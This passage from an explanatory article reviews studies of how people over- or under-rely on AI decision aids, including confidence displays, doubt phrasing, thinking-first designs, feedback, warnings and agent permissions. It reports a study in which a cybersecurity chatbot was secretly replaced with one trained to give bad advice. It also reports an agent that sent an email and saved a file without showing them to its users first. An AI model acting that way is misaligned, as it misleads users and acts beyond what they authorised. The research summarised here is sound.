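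Overall performance is also misleading when people can do little to improve on an aid's answers. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan on detecting fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was much better than the participants. Even a person who chose perfectly between their own answer and the AI's would have scored only slightly higher than someone who always followed the AI. The participants' failure to beat the AI is therefore weak evidence of how well they used its advice.

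## What helps people rely on an aid when they should

A remedy for overreliance can make people better at spotting an aid's errors, or it can just make them follow the aid less. Suppose a warning makes the trainee who labelled 100 difficult films switch to the aid's answer a third less often, whether that answer is right or wrong. Her overreliance falls from 50% to 33%, but her accuracy also falls, from 81% to about 77%.

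Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed studies from 2012 to mid-2022 and found mixed results for most remedies, with little sign that the remedies improved how well people and AI perform together. Nearly all the more recent evidence comes from students or online participants doing tasks that took less than an hour.

### Showing how confident the aid is

The best evidence from professionals comes from a study of pilots. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested an aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.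 They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response was not working, so the display seems to have done more than raise or lower their overall trust.

However, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) and Fletcher and colleagues (2017) reported that operators in their experiments relied on aids poorly even when they knew how likely the aids were to be right.

Better trust may also fail to produce better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, from details such as age and occupation. Participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and an AI's. Those who saw the AI's confidence chose its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who did not see it relied on the AI about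 equally at every confidence level. This difference also appeared when participants had to choose without seeing the AI's prediction. Yet showing confidence did not make the final decisions more accurate.

The likely reason is that the same cases were hard for people and the AI. When the AI's confidence was low, participants' own predictions were no better than the AI's. The X-ray aid is right on half of the 100 adult films with haze in both lungs. If a display showed 50% confidence on those films, a doctor who reads 80% of them correctly could ignore the aid and make 30 fewer errors than by following it, but a doctor who was also right on only half of them would gain nothing.

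A display can do harm if its figures are wrong. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, with advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. Participants answered alone, then saw the advice with a label of high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label fitted the advice (high for right answers, low for wrong ones), but by only 2 when it was the wrong way round. The labels were nearly useless overall, since they fitted on eight puzzles and misled on seven. The experiment shows that people follow confidence labels. It doesn't show that labels help, because nobody received the advice without one.

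### Confidence and doubt in language models

Language models are hard to fit with such a display because their confidence figures are often too high. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a test in which models gave their confidence in each of four possible answers to a question. Only one answer could be right, so the four figures should add up to 100%. When the answers appeared as the model's own, the totals averaged roughly 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. When the same answers appeared to come from a user, the average totals were 135% to 243%. Asking a model to judge an answer as if someone else had written it might therefore reduce the exaggeration, but would not remove it.

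Some parts of a long answer may also be more reliable than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of showing a model's uncertainty, which covered its whole answer, each step of its reasoning or each word. 192 graduates without medical jobs answered eight hard medical questions, four of which the model got right. Participants could also search the web or follow links.

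| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 66% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 66% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Each step | 67% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73% | 65% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Marking uncertain words made people agree with the model more. Showing uncertainty for each step made them search the web on 25% of questions instead of 34%, perhaps because the display seemed like a substitute for checking. Showing uncertainty for each step or for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own answers. That may have been an improvement, since they were wrong about a third of the time.

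Another weakness of the word display is that it used the probability the model gave to each word as it generated the text, which is not the probability that a claim is true. A word can have a low probability because a synonym was also likely, and a false statement can consist entirely of words with high probabilities.

Makers can also have a model express doubt in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% of those that began with "I'm completely sure it's". They relied on "I would answer it's", which states no level of confidence, as often as on "I'm fairly sure it's". Such a sharp drop in reliance when a model expresses doubt can cause underreliance. If a model says it is not sure about answers that are right 60% of the time, people who could only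 guess between two options will reject advice that would have helped them.

A larger experiment gave more encouraging results. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine that used a language model. When its answers opened by expressing doubt in the first person, participants had less confidence in it and agreed with it less, but their own answers became more accurate. Impersonal wording had a weaker effect. Companies may have little incentive to add such phrases, though. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites the suggestion that models sound certain partly because developers tune them to people's preferences, and people prefer answers that sound certain.

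### Making people think before they see the answer

Some designs are meant to start a person's own analysis before the aid's answer can replace it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three, which they call "cognitive forcing functions". Participants had to ask for the AI's suggestion, give their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table combines the three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, and compares them with showing the suggestion and an explanation at once.

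| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the task difficult (1–5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Would like to use the system often (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

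Thinking first reduced overreliance but barely changed overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these figures imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. People seem to have gained about as many correct answers when the AI was wrong as they lost when it was right. Both groups were also much less accurate than the AI alone.

People found the thinking-first designs more complex but not more difficult, and there was no significant difference in how much they wanted to use them. However, people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that chooses the design its customers like best may choose one that leads to worse decisions when the system is wrong.

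The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct choices (the right ingredient and the best replacement for it) rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant.

Committing to an answer first helps only if people know when their answer is good. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people gave an answer and then saw an AI's. When the two differed, participants adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time if they had been least confident in their own, but 36% if they had been most confident. This is sensible for people whose confidence matches their accuracy, but having to answer first may make an overconfident doctor harder to correct.

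A milder measure is to give the reasoning without the answer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo and colleagues (2024) tested this with 400 people, who answered questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities with advice from GPT-4o. Some participants received an argument that implied the answer without stating it, or a calculation without its last step. Others saw advice with uncertain words highlighted. On the admission test questions, both measures made people better at resisting wrong advice. They also seemed to make people follow right advice less, but that decrease was not significant. On the estimates, people who had to finish the calculation were more likely to ignore good advice altogether. Neither measure improved accuracy.

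The biggest drawback of reading films before seeing the aid's labels may be the time it takes. If a doctor spends two minutes on each film, reading all 1,000 this way takes more than 33 hours, and the aid saves her no time. Reading only the 100 children's films this way takes just over three hours and focuses her effort where the aid is weak.

### Telling people how they did

Quick feedback has worked better than most displays. It let Li and Steyvers' participants correct for an AI's overconfidence and led Jones and colleagues' participants to take an advisor's record into account. Together with payment, it made Shaw and Nave's participants better at telling an AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

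But these experimenters knew the answers in advance. To give its doctors useful feedback, a hospital would have to find out what happened to patients whose films the aid labelled normal, for example by having a second radiologist read a random sample of those films. One doctor may see too few children's films in a month to learn anything from them, but pooling the results from 20 doctors who saw five each would give the hospital 100.

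### Stating what an aid is for and how well it does each task

Pooled results could also help doctors put the aid in a better category. If a notice gave the X-ray aid's accuracy separately for adults and children, instead of one overall figure, a doctor could choose to use the aid only on adults' X-rays. The notice would take hardly any longer to read.

Few studies have tested this remedy directly, but research on single accuracy figures is relevant. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment with an aid for telling friend from foe in combat. People who knew how reliable the aid was trusted and relied on it more than people who did not. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, cite work by Ming Yin and colleagues in which a model's stated accuracy affected people's trust, but significantly less once they had seen how accurate the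 model was in use. A stated figure should therefore matter most for new users and for tasks too rare for anyone to build up experience.

Knowing an aid's purpose can make its errors easier to understand without improving how people use it. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues told 130 people that a model could classify only cats and dogs. Participants then had 18 seconds to correct the model's five mistakes on each grid of 15 pictures. Each mistake had a yellow border to show low confidence. One group saw mistakes on cats and dogs, while the other saw mistakes on animals the model had not been trained on, such as squirrels. The second group felt they understood the model better but were no more willing to rely on it. They corrected mistakes faster but caught fewer of them.

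A description also goes out of date if the aid changes. Lit and colleagues asked 15 people to set up a work computer with help from what they introduced as a new cybersecurity chatbot. For the last two of five tasks, the researchers secretly replaced it with a version they had trained to give bad advice, such as running several antivirus programs at once. Eight participants followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it. They resisted most when the advice contradicted what they already knew, as when the chatbot told them to turn off the automatic screen lock. The group was very small, but after three good answers from what was labeled a "cybersecurity chatbot", people evidently did not check whether the description still held.

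### Letting people meet failures in training

Trainers can tell people that an aid sometimes fails, or let them see it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey compared the two in 2008, in an experiment with 24 people who used an aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process plant. People who had seen the aid fail during training later checked more of the relevant information before accepting its diagnoses than people who had only heard that it could fail, but the training did not remove the risk that someone would follow a wrong diagnosis.

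This result strengthens the suspicion that the practice stop, more than the explanation, protected drivers' trust in the German experiment. Mehrotra and colleagues also report two studies in which teams trained to calibrate their trust said their trust in an automated teammate was more robust over time, though robust trust is not necessarily well calibrated.

Training has to present failures without exaggerating how common they are. Suppose a doctor expects the X-ray aid to be right on 90% of adult films, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen it read ten films. Her trainer shows her 20 adult films and includes ten errors so that she sees every type. If she treats these as a fair sample, her estimate falls to 63%, and she ignores an aid that makes half as many errors as she does. The trainer should tell her how rare the errors are in normal use and concentrate on what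 the misread films look like.

The effect may also wear off. In the experiment with the cat-feeding robot, most of the distrust caused by a failed demonstration had disappeared after a week of imaginary use. Nobody in Bahner and colleagues' study used the aid for months afterwards, so the study cannot show how often a hospital would need to repeat the training.

### Presentation, warnings and apologies

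Most remedies that act on feeling try to reduce it. Dreyfuss and Raux's "black box" presentation, for instance, reduced overuse of an AI compared with a humanlike one. In several studies that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, people found humanlike systems more trustworthy or more benevolent, but their trust was no better calibrated. In one study, however, people's compliance matched an aid's reliability more closely as the aid became more humanlike. Removing an aid's face and name is easy, but the evidence does not show that it always helps.

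Warnings can lower trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed most of their 500 participants a series of cards about the risks of language models, some specific to health and some explaining how the risks arise. The rest saw only a standard disclaimer. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations with a chatbot. Trust averaged 2.73 on a five-point scale among those who had seen cards and 3.13 among the others. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones, but explaining the causes made no significant difference.

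The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a language model (3.85, compared with 3.97 with the disclaimer alone). They lowered trust most among people who knew less about AI, who otherwise trusted the models more than others did. They also made people more inclined to choose ordinary web searches over language models for medical questions and for help with living with a condition, but not for emotional companionship. This looks more selective than a general loss of trust. But Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes, not whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, so we can't tell whether the lower trust was better justified.

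Bo and colleagues measured how people behaved when a plain disclaimer reminded them to verify the advice because the model might not know their full situation. On the law questions, the disclaimer was the only intervention that significantly improved the ratio of following right advice to following wrong advice. It had no such benefit on the estimates, and it did not significantly raise accuracy on either task. Each person saw it only a few times, and Bo and colleagues expect that users may learn to ignore a warning that appears with every answer.

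An apology may help when trust has fallen too far after an error. Paul Robinette and colleagues tested this in 2015 with 319 people in a simulated office evacuation, after a guide robot had made a mistake. An apology or a promise to do better restored trust when the robot offered it as it next asked people to follow, but not immediately after the mistake. An apology gives no evidence that the robot has become a better guide, however, so it could also restore trust in a robot that was still faulty.

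There is little other evidence on repairing trust. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* observes that researchers have paid less attention to how people adjust their reliance after an error than to what makes them trust an aid initially. For the X-ray aid, a useful message after the week of bad labels would give the cause (the new machine), the films affected, the date of the repair and the aid's accuracy since then. A doctor could then trust the aid again on the right films, or withhold her trust if the new figures were poor.

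### When the aid acts instead of advising

A doctor who doubts an aid's label on an X-ray can ignore it. If the aid also writes to patients, she may learn of a mistake only after it has sent the letter. Even a letter with the correct diagnosis could distress a patient she had meant to tell in person. She has to judge what the aid should be allowed to do without asking her, as well as whether it will be right.

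Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied this with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. Twenty computer science students used it for five everyday tasks with invented documents and a test email account. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask before acting |
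|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend an internship | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 participants were concerned that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that people regret an action because they had not authorised it rather than because the agent did it badly. Similarly, with the schedule, eight students were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

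The students had asked the agent to draft and send the email. One of them acknowledged this but still thought the agent should have paused for a review. The students had apparently approved the goal but not the final text. The email also had the lowest success rating, so doubts about its quality may explain part of the drop in trust.

Pochampally and colleagues argue that actions that people cannot undo and that others can see lower trust more than high stakes alone. They point to the assignment check, which had the highest stakes but caused little concern. But the agent only checked the assignment, and the student still decided what to submit. The experiment cannot separate the effects of stakes, reversibility and visibility to others, and everyone did the tasks in the same order.

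The researchers propose that agents show a preview before any action that is irreversible or visible to others, let users set permissions for each type of action, and keep a log of smaller changes. They have not tested these remedies. Previews take time, and detailed permissions may lead users to allow everything or nothing. If a busy doctor had to approve the X-ray aid's actions 50 times a day, she might start approving letters unread, which would be another form of overreliance. The aid could file its labels without approval, since she can correct those later, and require approval only for letters.
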